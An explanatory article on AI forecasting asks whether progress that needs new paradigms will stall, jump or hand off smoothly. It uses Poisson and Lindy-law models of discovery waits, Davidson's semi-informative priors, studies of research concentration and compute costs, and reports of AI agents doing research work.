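# Whether AI progress that depends on new paradigms stalls or jumps

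## What it means for AI progress to depend on discoveries

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves partly because developers do more of what already works, and partly because someone occasionally finds a method that works differently. Many researchers think current methods alone will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. They think at least one more discovery is needed, and nobody knows when it will come. They disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress. Some expect long stalls. Others expect a stall that ends in a sudden jump, because computing power and money will accumulate during the stall. Still others think the next method will take over so quickly that the overall trend will barely change.

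### Paradigms, discoveries and refinements

In AI, a paradigm is a basic way of building systems within which people make many smaller improvements. One example is deep learning, in which engineers set up a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, instead of writing rules by hand. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the connections between the units to improve the outputs. Paradigms can sit inside one another, as the Transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, does within deep learning. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, while a Transformer compares all the words of a passage with one another at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could use far more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations,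 or FLOP). Most of today's large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text, descend from the Transformer.

Reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers make one by training an LLM further with reinforcement learning, which gives a numerical reward for correct answers, until it works through a problem at length before answering. The network is still a Transformer, but the later training changed. So did the allocation of compute, because a reasoning model can use much more of it on a hard question than on an easy one.

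The Transformer and reasoning training both count here as discoveries, meaning new methods that smaller refinements of the old one would not have produced. The Transformer started a paradigm, and reasoning training greatly extended one. Refinements include cleaner data, better settings or a more efficient way to do the same calculation. Developers can also add compute without changing the method.

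*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough estimates for the ordinary sources of growth. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these give growth of a little over elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. The algorithmic factor includes both refinements and discoveries. The report attributes most of it to many small changes that accumulate, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

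People who agree that AGI "needs something new" may mean different things. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe (pretrain a large Transformer on human text, fine-tune it in several stages, and give it extra compute when it answers) will not reach AGI. But they class many of the missing pieces, such as much longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training, as evolutions of the current paradigm. Large research communities are already working on those. They use "paradigm shift" only for completely new architectures or training procedures.

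The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point with a family tree in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Its landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If AGI comes from a different branch than today's LLMs, the question is how far back the two branches split. According to Alexander, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still be a deep learning system, but not an LLM, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning plus something else.

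### Why falling returns to pretraining raise the question

For some years the field could largely put off the question. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training an LLM, teaches the model to predict text, and its results improve with model size, data and compute along approximate power laws. These gains are dependable but expensive, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. One paradigm was enough while developers could afford the next multiple. Once that gets too expensive, or good text runs short, growth has to come from something else. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) presents recent history this way, with gains in base models leveling off as scaling grew too costly and reasoning driving much of the growth since. On that model, the exponential continues only if new breakthroughs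 keep arriving, so anyone who extends the recent curve is also predicting those breakthroughs, perhaps without noticing. The same history is also consistent with a more optimistic view, since a new source of growth did appear when the old one slowed.

### Three readings

A *stall* is a period in which the best systems improve much more slowly than their earlier trend. The world could still change a great deal during a stall, because existing systems could keep getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without growth in spending, the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year if present trends held. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

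A *jump* is an improvement that achieves in a short time what would have taken years on the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress it equals. A 2007 jump in computer chess ratings, for example, equaled a bit over five years. The method takes some judgment, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend.

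In a *hand-off*, a new method takes over at about the time the old one slows, so the overall trend neither stalls nor jumps.

One reading is that AI progress will consist mostly of long stalls, because nobody can schedule a discovery and spending money on a search does not guarantee a find. A commenter on *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of a debate on the pace of AI, wrote that a new paradigm might take centuries. In a milder version of this view, useful refinements continue between discoveries, but progress is much slower than before.

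People who hold the stall-then-jump view agree that progress would stall until the discovery, but they expect a jump afterward. During a stall, chip factories keep running, and data centers, savings and trained engineers remain. These form an *overhang*, meaning computing power, money, data or skill that already exists and that a new method could use immediately. A longer stall creates a larger overhang, and so a larger jump. Some people instead expect a jump because they think the missing idea is powerful in itself. Steven Byrnes forecasts in *Foom & Doom 1* that perhaps 0–30 person-years of research will separate a new paradigm's first impressive results from superintelligence. He expects the paradigm to need very little compute, so the jump he forecasts would not require resources to accumulate first.

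On the hand-off reading, there is no long wait for a new paradigm. Alexander argues that as long as LLMs keep improving with scale, the leading companies have no reason to gamble on a replacement. If scaling failed, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it left off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the history of computing hardware the same way. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios and other small niches, and the computer industry switched to them.

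### Four quantities

The stall and stall-then-jump readings both assume that the old method will slow well before the new one is ready. The hand-off reading can accept that AGI needs a discovery and still reject this assumption. The disagreement between the first two readings is about four quantities.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Measure capability in years of earlier progress, so that the old trend runs at 1 per year. Let *g* be the steady improvement that refinement and added compute still deliver each year between discoveries. Let *λ* be the arrival rate, the average number of discoveries per year, and *s* the step size, how much one discovery adds. The average pace over the long run is then

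*g* + *λ* × *s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *g* is 0.2 and a discovery comes every ten years, so *λ* is 0.1. If each discovery is worth 3 years of earlier progress, the average pace is 0.5, half the old trend, and progress stalls with a modest jump once a decade. If each is worth 20 years, the average pace is 2.2, and about nine-tenths of all progress arrives in jumps, even though the waits between discoveries are the same.

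The fourth quantity is whether the step size grows with the wait. Suppose a discovery is worth 3 years of progress plus half a year for every year the field has waited. After ten years the step is 8 and the average pace is back to the old trend of 1.0, though the progress arrives in jumps. After twenty years the step is 13 and the average pace is 0.85. Without that growth, doubling the wait from ten years to twenty would have cut the pace from 0.5 to 0.35. So if overhangs do enlarge the next step, a longer wait loses less progress in the long run than it seems to, and it makes the eventual jump larger. If they don't, a longer wait is mostly lost time. Later sections estimate these quantities where the evidence allows.

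The formula deliberately treats the arrival rate as fixed, though a slowdown might itself lead researchers to look for alternatives. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to reaching the limits of the current paradigm. A stronger response would bring the outcome closer to a hand-off.

### When AGI arrives, and how abruptly

People often confuse the question of when AGI will arrive with the question of how fast takeoff will be. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Sam Altman separates the two questions in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that takeoff could be slow or fast in either case.

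AGI could arrive early or late, and gradually or abruptly, in any combination. It might arrive in 2029 after steady, visible progress, or the field might stall for two decades and then, in 2050, go from disappointing systems to superhuman ones within a year. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument, without fully endorsing it, that timing and abruptness may be linked, because the compute overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, so an early arrival would tend to be more gradual. The link fails if overhangs shrink with time, or if the speed of takeoff depends mainly on the technology, as one commenter on that post objected.

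People often reason that AGI needs a new paradigm, so it is far off, so there is no need to worry yet. Even if the first step is sound, the last one depends on an assumption about how abruptly AGI would arrive. Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a slow takeoff gives people time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, while in a fast one they have only what they prepared beforehand.

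Continuity is also different from speed. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes it in its textbook as a measure of surprise, and progress at any speed can follow a predictable curve or break with its trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes among kinds of discontinuity, which include a sudden rise in capability, a sudden rise in the rate of improvement, and a sudden ability to use idle hardware or knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even aggressive forecasts of AGI's arrival are compatible with a gradual path afterward.

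### The same event on different measures

Whether something counts as a jump depends a good deal on the measure. For example, a benchmark might consist of ten-step problems and give credit only when every step is right. If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 0.1% to about 3% to 35%. Single-step accuracy rises by the same amount each time, but most of the gain in the score comes from the second rise. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how many of the apparently sudden abilities of LLMs are of this kind.

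The compute-equivalent gain avoids that problem by measuring how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. But this gain can depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes improvements that give the same gain at every level of compute from scale-dependent ones, whose gain can grow with compute. A scale-dependent improvement may look like a minor refinement in a university lab and like a jump in the largest training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps only twentyfold at a small scale of 10^16 FLOP.

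The economic effects of AI can be more or less sudden than the technical progress behind them. Under a well-known test from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress could fail this test. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and that part doubles every year, while the rest stands still. At this constant growth rate, AI adds 0.1% of today's output in the first year, 1.6% in the fifth and about 51% in the tenth. Conversely, a sudden advance inside a laboratory can spread gradually because companies are slow to adopt it or regulators are slow to allow it.

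Progress that seems sudden at the time can look steady in hindsight. Alexander, explaining a view of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Later, somebody finds the right scale and plots the AI's progress as a straight line.

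## How long a wait for a discovery lasts

The best argument for expecting long stalls relies on simple probability and doesn't need a theory of intelligence. If discoveries arrive at random, long gaps between them are normal even when the average rate is high. The wait for AGI is longer if it needs several discoveries, and very long waits become much more likely if nobody knows the average rate.

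### Random arrivals at a known rate

The simplest model treats discoveries as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate, like clicks on a Geiger counter. If an average of *λ* discoveries arrive per year, the chance that *t* years pass without one is e^(−*λt*).

Suppose a discovery comes every five years on average, so *λ* is 0.2, each is worth five years of progress at the earlier pace, and nothing improves in between. The long-run pace is then 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the old trend, but about 82% of calendar years contain no discovery. About 37% of five-year periods contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. The field makes no progress in the periods with none and at least ten years' worth in the periods with two or more.

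Long gaps also take up a disproportionate share of the time. In this example, only 14% of gaps last longer than ten years, but they cover 41% of the time. The gap around a randomly chosen date lasts ten years on average, twice the average for all gaps. A long stall may therefore seem like stronger evidence than it is that discoveries have become rarer.

None of this makes progress slow on average. The table compares three ways to average ten years of progress per decade. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical decade is from that average.

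| Average time between discoveries | Worth of each, in years of earlier progress | Five-year periods with no discovery | Standard deviation over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.7% | 3 years of progress |
| 5 years | 5 | 37% | 7 years of progress |
| 20 years | 20 | 78% | 14 years of progress |

Rarer, larger discoveries produce both more stalls and larger jumps. If discoveries come once every five years on average and each is worth five years of progress, a decade has a 14% chance of containing none and the same chance of containing four or more, which would bring at least twenty years of progress. Evidence that discoveries are rare and irregular therefore shows that progress will be uneven, which both the stall and stall-then-jump readings predict. The stall reading also requires a lower average pace. If each discovery were worth only two years of progress, periods without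 one would be just as common, but the average pace would fall to 0.4 years of progress per year, and the jumps would no longer make up for the waits.

A Poisson process is also memoryless, meaning that under a constant rate the time remaining does not depend on the time already elapsed (Ord, 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). If the rate is one discovery per five years, the expected wait is still five more years even after nine years without one.

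### Several discoveries in sequence

AGI might need more than one discovery. If it needs *k* of them, and work on each can begin only after the previous one is made, the total wait averages *k*/*λ*, where *λ* is the rate of discovery, with a standard deviation of √*k*/*λ*. At a rate of one every five years, four discoveries take 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years.

As more discoveries are needed in sequence, the average total wait grows faster than its spread, so a long sequence is slower but proportionally more predictable. The chance of a quick success falls sharply. At this rate, a single discovery has a 63% chance of arriving within five years, while the chance is 26% for two, 8% for three, and about 2% for four. This is probably closest to what people mean when they say that AGI is several breakthroughs away and therefore distant.

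However, this argument assumes that the four discoveries must be made in sequence. If separate groups can look for all four at once, and each search takes five years on average, the last discovery arrives after a little over 10 years on average, instead of 20. Estimating the wait from a list of abilities that today's systems lack therefore requires knowing which of them depend on others.

### When nobody knows the rate

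Nobody knows the arrival rate of AI discoveries, so the expected wait for the next one grows as time passes without one. Suppose there is an even chance that discoveries come every five years on average or every fifty. The expected wait at the start is 27.5 years. Now suppose ten years pass with no discovery. A gap that long is less likely at the high rate than at the low one, so the probability of the low rate rises from 50% to 86%, and the expected further wait rises to about 44 years. The forecast changes only because the observer has a new estimate of the rate, not because the field has changed.

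Ord works out the general case, in which every rate between zero and some maximum seems equally likely at the outset. For long waits, the chance of waiting longer than a time *t* then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so doubling the wait only halves its probability. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, and it appears even though each possible rate, taken alone, would give an exponential wait.

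The heavy tail comes from the possibility that the rate of discovery is very close to zero. Ord points out that the tail eventually fades if we can be certain the rate is above some floor. It therefore matters a lot whether there is a good reason to rule out a rate of, say, one discovery every five hundred years.

### Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

Alexander uses this kind of reasoning against people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Nine years had passed since the Transformer, so another discovery of that size should take about nine more. For one as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the estimate is sixteen years.

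A short derivation appears in *Statistics for lazy people part 1*. Suppose the present is a random moment within the whole wait, so that the fraction already elapsed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If *a* years have passed, the wait will last more than *t* further years only if the elapsed fraction is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is simply

*a*/(*a* + *t*)

The same formula follows from Ord's approach, starting with all rates equally likely and then learning that *a* years have passed without a discovery.

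With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine further years is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, so there is a 25% chance that the discovery comes within three years. For deep learning, it takes a little over five years to reach a 25% chance. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another paradigm shift of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. That is about when people who expect LLMs to suffice think AGI will come.

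This is a good reply to anyone who takes "needs a new paradigm" to mean "far away." But Alexander reports only the probabilities of shorter waits. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years (until after 2107), and a 5% chance of waiting more than 171 years.

A known, constant rate with the same nine-year median would give a 21% chance of a discovery within three years, close to Alexander's 25%, but only a 0.2% chance of a wait beyond 81 years. Not knowing the rate therefore makes a short wait slightly more likely and a very long wait much more likely, while making waits in between less likely. *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an earlier argument of this type by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who were forecasting when the remaining path to AGI would become clear.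 From the higher chance of a short wait, they concluded that people with a heavy-tailed forecast should emphasize short-term strategies more than people with a less skewed forecast and the same median.

The average wait under Lindy's formula is infinite. If every wait longer than a century is counted as exactly a century, the average is about 22 years. With a cutoff of a thousand years it is 42, and with ten thousand it is 63. The average keeps growing with the cutoff because very long waits don't become unlikely fast enough for it to level off, but most of that growth comes from waits so long that nine years of observation provide no evidence about them. Ord warns about this sensitivity and thinks it is a smaller problem for the median or the 90th percentile. A forecast should therefore give little weight to the infinite mean and more to the one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than 81 years.

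Even that figure depends on allowing for very low rates of discovery. If we are sure that discoveries of this size come at least once every fifty years on average, the chance of waiting more than 81 years falls from 10% to 2%. Alexander calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound" because he expects a growing field to make discoveries faster. If he is right, very long waits are less likely for that reason too, but the formula alone doesn't justify his expectation.

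### From a wait to a stall

A long wait for the next discovery causes a stall only if the present method slows down first. Alexander also applies Lindy's law to when that slowdown might come, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He dates the current era of scaling from 2019 and so expects the trend to continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two. He recommends this only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box.

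Alexander's two estimates can be combined by assuming that the end of the trend and the arrival of the next discovery are independent, that each follows Lindy's formula, and that the trend ends in a slowdown. There is then about a 54% chance that the trend ends before the discovery comes, and a 31% chance of a gap between them longer than ten years. These numbers are rough, and Alexander would reject the assumption of independence, since he expects companies to find a replacement soon after scaling fails. Still, given only the two ages, a decade-long stall would be fairly ordinary.

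### Which discovery starts the clock

The nine-year figure is the time since one event, and Alexander lists several other landmarks. The table applies the formula to each, as of 2026.

| Last event of the relevant size | Years since | 25% chance within | Median further wait | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
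| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Choosing among these rows requires judging how large the missing discovery is, which the formula cannot determine. The estimated median wait is two years if AGI needs an advance on the scale of reasoning training, but most of a lifetime if it needs one comparable to the first multi-layer networks.

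The formula also works badly just after an event. On the day after the Transformer paper appeared, Lindy's law would have given even odds of another discovery that large by the following day. Tom Davidson, who studied AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Few people would guess that it will stand for only one more month, because they know how long buildings usually last. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) concludes that reasoning from age alone tends to underestimate how long things last, unless they have already lasted much longer than expected. He adds that another starting assumption, which he finds plausible though not his favorite, would change "about as long again" to "about twice as long again."

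Late in a gap, the law overestimates the remaining wait. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning. A forecaster using the law in 1970 would have expected a further wait of three years, but the actual wait was forty. In 2009 the same forecaster would have expected 42 more years, but deep learning arrived the next year. Ord shows that across any completed wait, the estimate is too short for the first half and too long for the second. It is therefore too short as often as it is too long, but it can be badly wrong at almost every moment.

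An obvious improvement is to use more than one past event. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend such a formula. If *S* events have occurred in the *T* years since the first of them, counting that first one, the chance of no further event in *t* years is

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*)

With a single event, this is Lindy's law again. With the five landmarks since 1967, *S* is 5 and *T* is 59, which gives a median further wait of just under nine years, almost the same as Alexander's figure for the Transformer. But the 10% point falls from 81 years to about 35, and the average wait becomes finite, at about 15 years. Counting only deep learning and the Transformer gives a median of between six and seven years, and the 10% point is again about 35.

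So the most extreme part of the Lindy forecast comes largely from using a single data point. The additional data also have problems. Alexander chose his landmarks in hindsight, because they led to today's LLMs, and he didn't try to choose events of equal size. Four of the five also fall in the last sixteen years, which fits poorly with a constant rate. Either the rate has risen or recent events look more important now than they will in fifty years.

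### How many discoveries, and whether they are the right ones

Alexander's calculation gives the wait for one discovery as large as the Transformer. It gives the wait for AGI only if one such discovery is enough. When the rate is unknown and the last discovery was *a* years ago, the chance that *k* more will arrive in sequence within *t* years is

(*t*/(*a* + *t*))^*k*

| Discoveries still needed (*a* = 9) | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | 10% chance of more than |
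|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 9 years | 81 years |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 22 years | 166 years |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 35 years | 252 years |

Alexander's argument rests mostly on the 25% chance within three years, which drops to 6% if AGI needs two discoveries. The ten-year figures drop less sharply, and a 15% chance of three discoveries in a decade is still far too large to ignore.

A discovery could also be as large as the Transformer and still not supply what AGI is missing. Suppose only one in three discoveries of that size does, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Every wait in the first row of the table then triples, to a median of 27 years and a one-in-ten chance of more than 243 years. The other discoveries might still be useful, so AI in general could keep advancing in jumps during the long wait for AGI.

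### Davidson's yearly chance of AGI

Davidson avoids the problem of counting discoveries by forecasting AGI directly. He treats each year since 1956, when the field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. His only evidence about AI itself is the amount of effort so far and the fact that AGI has not arrived.

The traditional solution is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 64 years without success, it gives a 1-in-66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that AI's founders should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson regards this as far too optimistic, and the same optimism raises today's forecast.

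To fix this, he chose the chance of success in the first year by comparison with other ambitious projects. He looked at 11 technologies that scientific fields set out to build, which had a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he adjusted for that bias. He also considered how often technologies have transformed work and society, and how often mathematicians resolve famous conjectures (a rate of about 1 in 170 per year). He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, but described all of these arguments as fairly weak.

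In Lindy's formula, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to adding 299 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones. The chance of no AGI for *t* more years becomes 363/(363 + *t*), so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4% instead of 20%. Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by compute, which were both growing quickly, and this raised his overall central estimate to 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

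This model gives little support to a skeptic who cites seventy years of failure. Someone who began with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 would have lowered it only to 1 in 1,064 after 64 failures, so almost all of their skepticism was there at the start. Davidson therefore argues that the failure so far can rule out high confidence in an early arrival but cannot by itself justify a probability below about 5% for 2036.

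Davidson also tested what happens if AGI requires several separate achievements. Holding the chance of success in the first century fixed, he found that two requirements raise the 2036 figure for his central case from 4.2% to 5.4%, and a hundred raise it to 6.9%. In the table above, by contrast, each additional discovery makes an early arrival less likely. The results differ because Davidson assumes nothing about how many requirements are still unmet, and after decades of work perhaps only one remains. The wait grows with the number of discoveries left, so a forecaster who has no idea of that number can't conclude much from AGI being complicated.

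Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems have come to AGI, which he acknowledges some people will consider the most important evidence. He thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of 2021 were not nearly as capable as AGI. But he was writing before chatbots and reasoning models. His numbers are a useful starting point for argument, but on their own they are a poor guide to the state of AI in late 2026.

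### Whether the wait could last centuries

One commenter wrote that a new paradigm might take centuries and could not come within ten years, and concluded that if AGI needs one, the safety problem is practically solved. The claim that it might take centuries is defensible. Lindy's formula gives an 8% chance that a discovery as large as the Transformer takes more than a century, and a 23% chance if AGI needs three such discoveries. Davidson's central estimate puts an 80% probability on AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

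Some models allow for much longer waits. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed one that counts past insights, extrapolates the count in a straight line and treats the total needed for AGI as highly uncertain. It gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2060 and a median date after the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave it only 3% of the weight among the five models they compared, but they noted that models of this type put substantial probability on waits of several centuries. They thought this most likely reflects futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

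The claim that a breakthrough cannot come within ten years is much harder to defend. To be 95% sure of that under a constant rate, one would have to know that such discoveries come less than once every 195 years or so on average. Someone who doesn't know the rate can't justify that confidence, because the same ignorance that makes a wait of centuries possible also makes a short one likely. Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm, guesses it will take 5 to 25 years. Lindy's formula, with the clock starting at the Transformer, gives a 36% chance that the wait is shorter than 5 years and a 26% chance that it is longer than 25.

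## What makes the next discovery come sooner or later

The estimates so far assume that discoveries arrive at a constant rate, even where nobody knows what that rate is. But the rate depends on how many people are searching, where they search, what experiments they can afford and how much of the work AI systems can do. Even a moderate trend in the rate changes the forecast considerably. The table shows the effect of letting the rate rise or fall from a starting value that would give a median wait of nine years if it stayed constant.

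| Rate of discovery from now on | Median wait | Chance of waiting more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 5 years | under 0.1% |
| Doubles every 13 years | 7 years | 6% |
| Stays constant | 9 years | 21% |
| Halves every 13 years | 12 years | 39% |
| Halves every 3 years | never reached | 72% |

A rising rate shortens the median wait by a few years, but if the rate falls fast enough, the discovery may never happen. In the last row, it has only a 28% chance of ever happening.

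### Concentration on one paradigm

A successful paradigm attracts people and money, which may leave fewer people looking for its successor. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over them. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for almost everything. It stayed flat for decades, even through the start of the deep learning boom in 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

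The researchers also labeled 3.7 million authors each year by the branch (AI, systems or theory) in which they published most. They counted 918,862 label changes, 54% of them into AI. Even if equally many people entered and left AI, up to half of all changes would be into AI, so the imbalance is smaller than 54% might suggest. The figures imply a net inflow of at least 70,000 moves over 36 years.

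Lu and colleagues treated each noun in the titles and abstracts of papers as an idea they could follow over time. They counted a noun as established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. New nouns became more common after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and again after the Transformer, but the increase faded both times. The number of nouns in use also ended each cycle below the curve they had fitted to it, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. They infer that a bigger breakthrough takes up more of researchers' attention, which leaves less variety in the ideas that could produce the next one. A similar drop may have begun in the LLM era, though they consider the period since 2022 too short to be sure.

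Counting nouns is a poor way to measure ideas. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term can spread without a discovery behind it. Much industrial research never appears in papers. The Transformer's rise coincided with rapid growth in computing power and investment, so the data can't isolate its effect. The data also don't measure any delayed breakthrough.

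The number of researchers exploring alternatives can grow even as their share shrinks. Papers outside AI fell from 60% to 45% of computer science papers between 2017 and 2025, but their number still rose if the field as a whole grew by more than a third. The study's AI category is also very broad. It includes fuzzy logic, Bayesian statistics and route planning for robots, so a move into AI is not necessarily a move toward LLMs.

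When researchers concentrate on the current paradigm, they probably make discoveries that build on it sooner and discoveries that would replace it later. Reasoning training, which extended LLMs, arrived when attention was near its most concentrated. Deep learning, on the other hand, spent decades as a minority program that most of the field had discarded, as Lu and colleagues note. Its history shows that a small group can keep a valuable idea alive, but also that the majority can overlook one for decades.

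François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, makes a much stronger claim, that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years." *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. A delay that long is hard to explain by lost attention alone. About four years have passed since ChatGPT made LLMs the center of the industry. If the boom had halved the search for alternatives throughout that time, the search would be two years behind, or four if the boom had stopped it completely.

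Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay holds only if the loss began earlier, continues for years to come, or does damage that outlasts the boom, such as leaving a generation of students who never learned anything but LLMs. AGI must also depend on something outside the LLM paradigm, since otherwise the concentration on LLMs may have brought it closer. Even then, the chips, engineers and AI tools that the boom paid for may speed up the search for alternatives, which would shorten the delay. Nobody has measured these effects, so his figure is best treated as an informed guess.

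### Harder ideas and more researchers

Discoveries may also slow down because researchers make the easier ones first. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that research productivity, the amount of progress per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, total effort would have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. Effort in AI has easily grown that fast lately, but if it stopped growing, the rate of discovery would follow the fourth row of the table above, and it would fall faster if funding collapsed.

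The 13-year figure is an aggregate covering much more than AI, and it measures progress in general rather than large discoveries. Adding researchers also helps less if they all try similar things, so concentrated attention and falling productivity reinforce each other.

### How much compute a discovery takes

If a discovery requires enormous experiments, only a few companies can make it, and a shortage of chips could delay it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took, using 36 pretraining innovations from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

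The Transformer took little computation to develop. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a more recent data-center chip, could do the same amount in about 11 hours at full speed. A quarter of the innovations in the catalog needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical work. Testing them could still require many chips.

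Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have fit within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. He thinks these figures underestimate what researchers could do under a cap, because they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier.

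However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled each year. If the trend holds, the median innovation of this kind will need about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, or 25,000 times as much as the Transformer. That is still well below what companies used for their largest training runs in 2025.

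These figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models, and all post-training innovations, including reasoning training. Most of the entries are refinements rather than discoveries in the sense used here.

Still, the catalog suggests that a lack of compute does not usually delay new ideas. The largest discovery in it was among those that needed the least compute, so the next one could plausibly come from a university or a small company. More compute would mainly help researchers test ideas and notice methods whose advantage appears only at scale. Export controls or a chip shortage would therefore probably delay the use of a new paradigm more than its invention.

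### AI systems as researchers

If AI could do research itself, it could speed up discovery much more than additional chips or people would. By the fall of 2026, it was doing much of the work around research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the company's research organization. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

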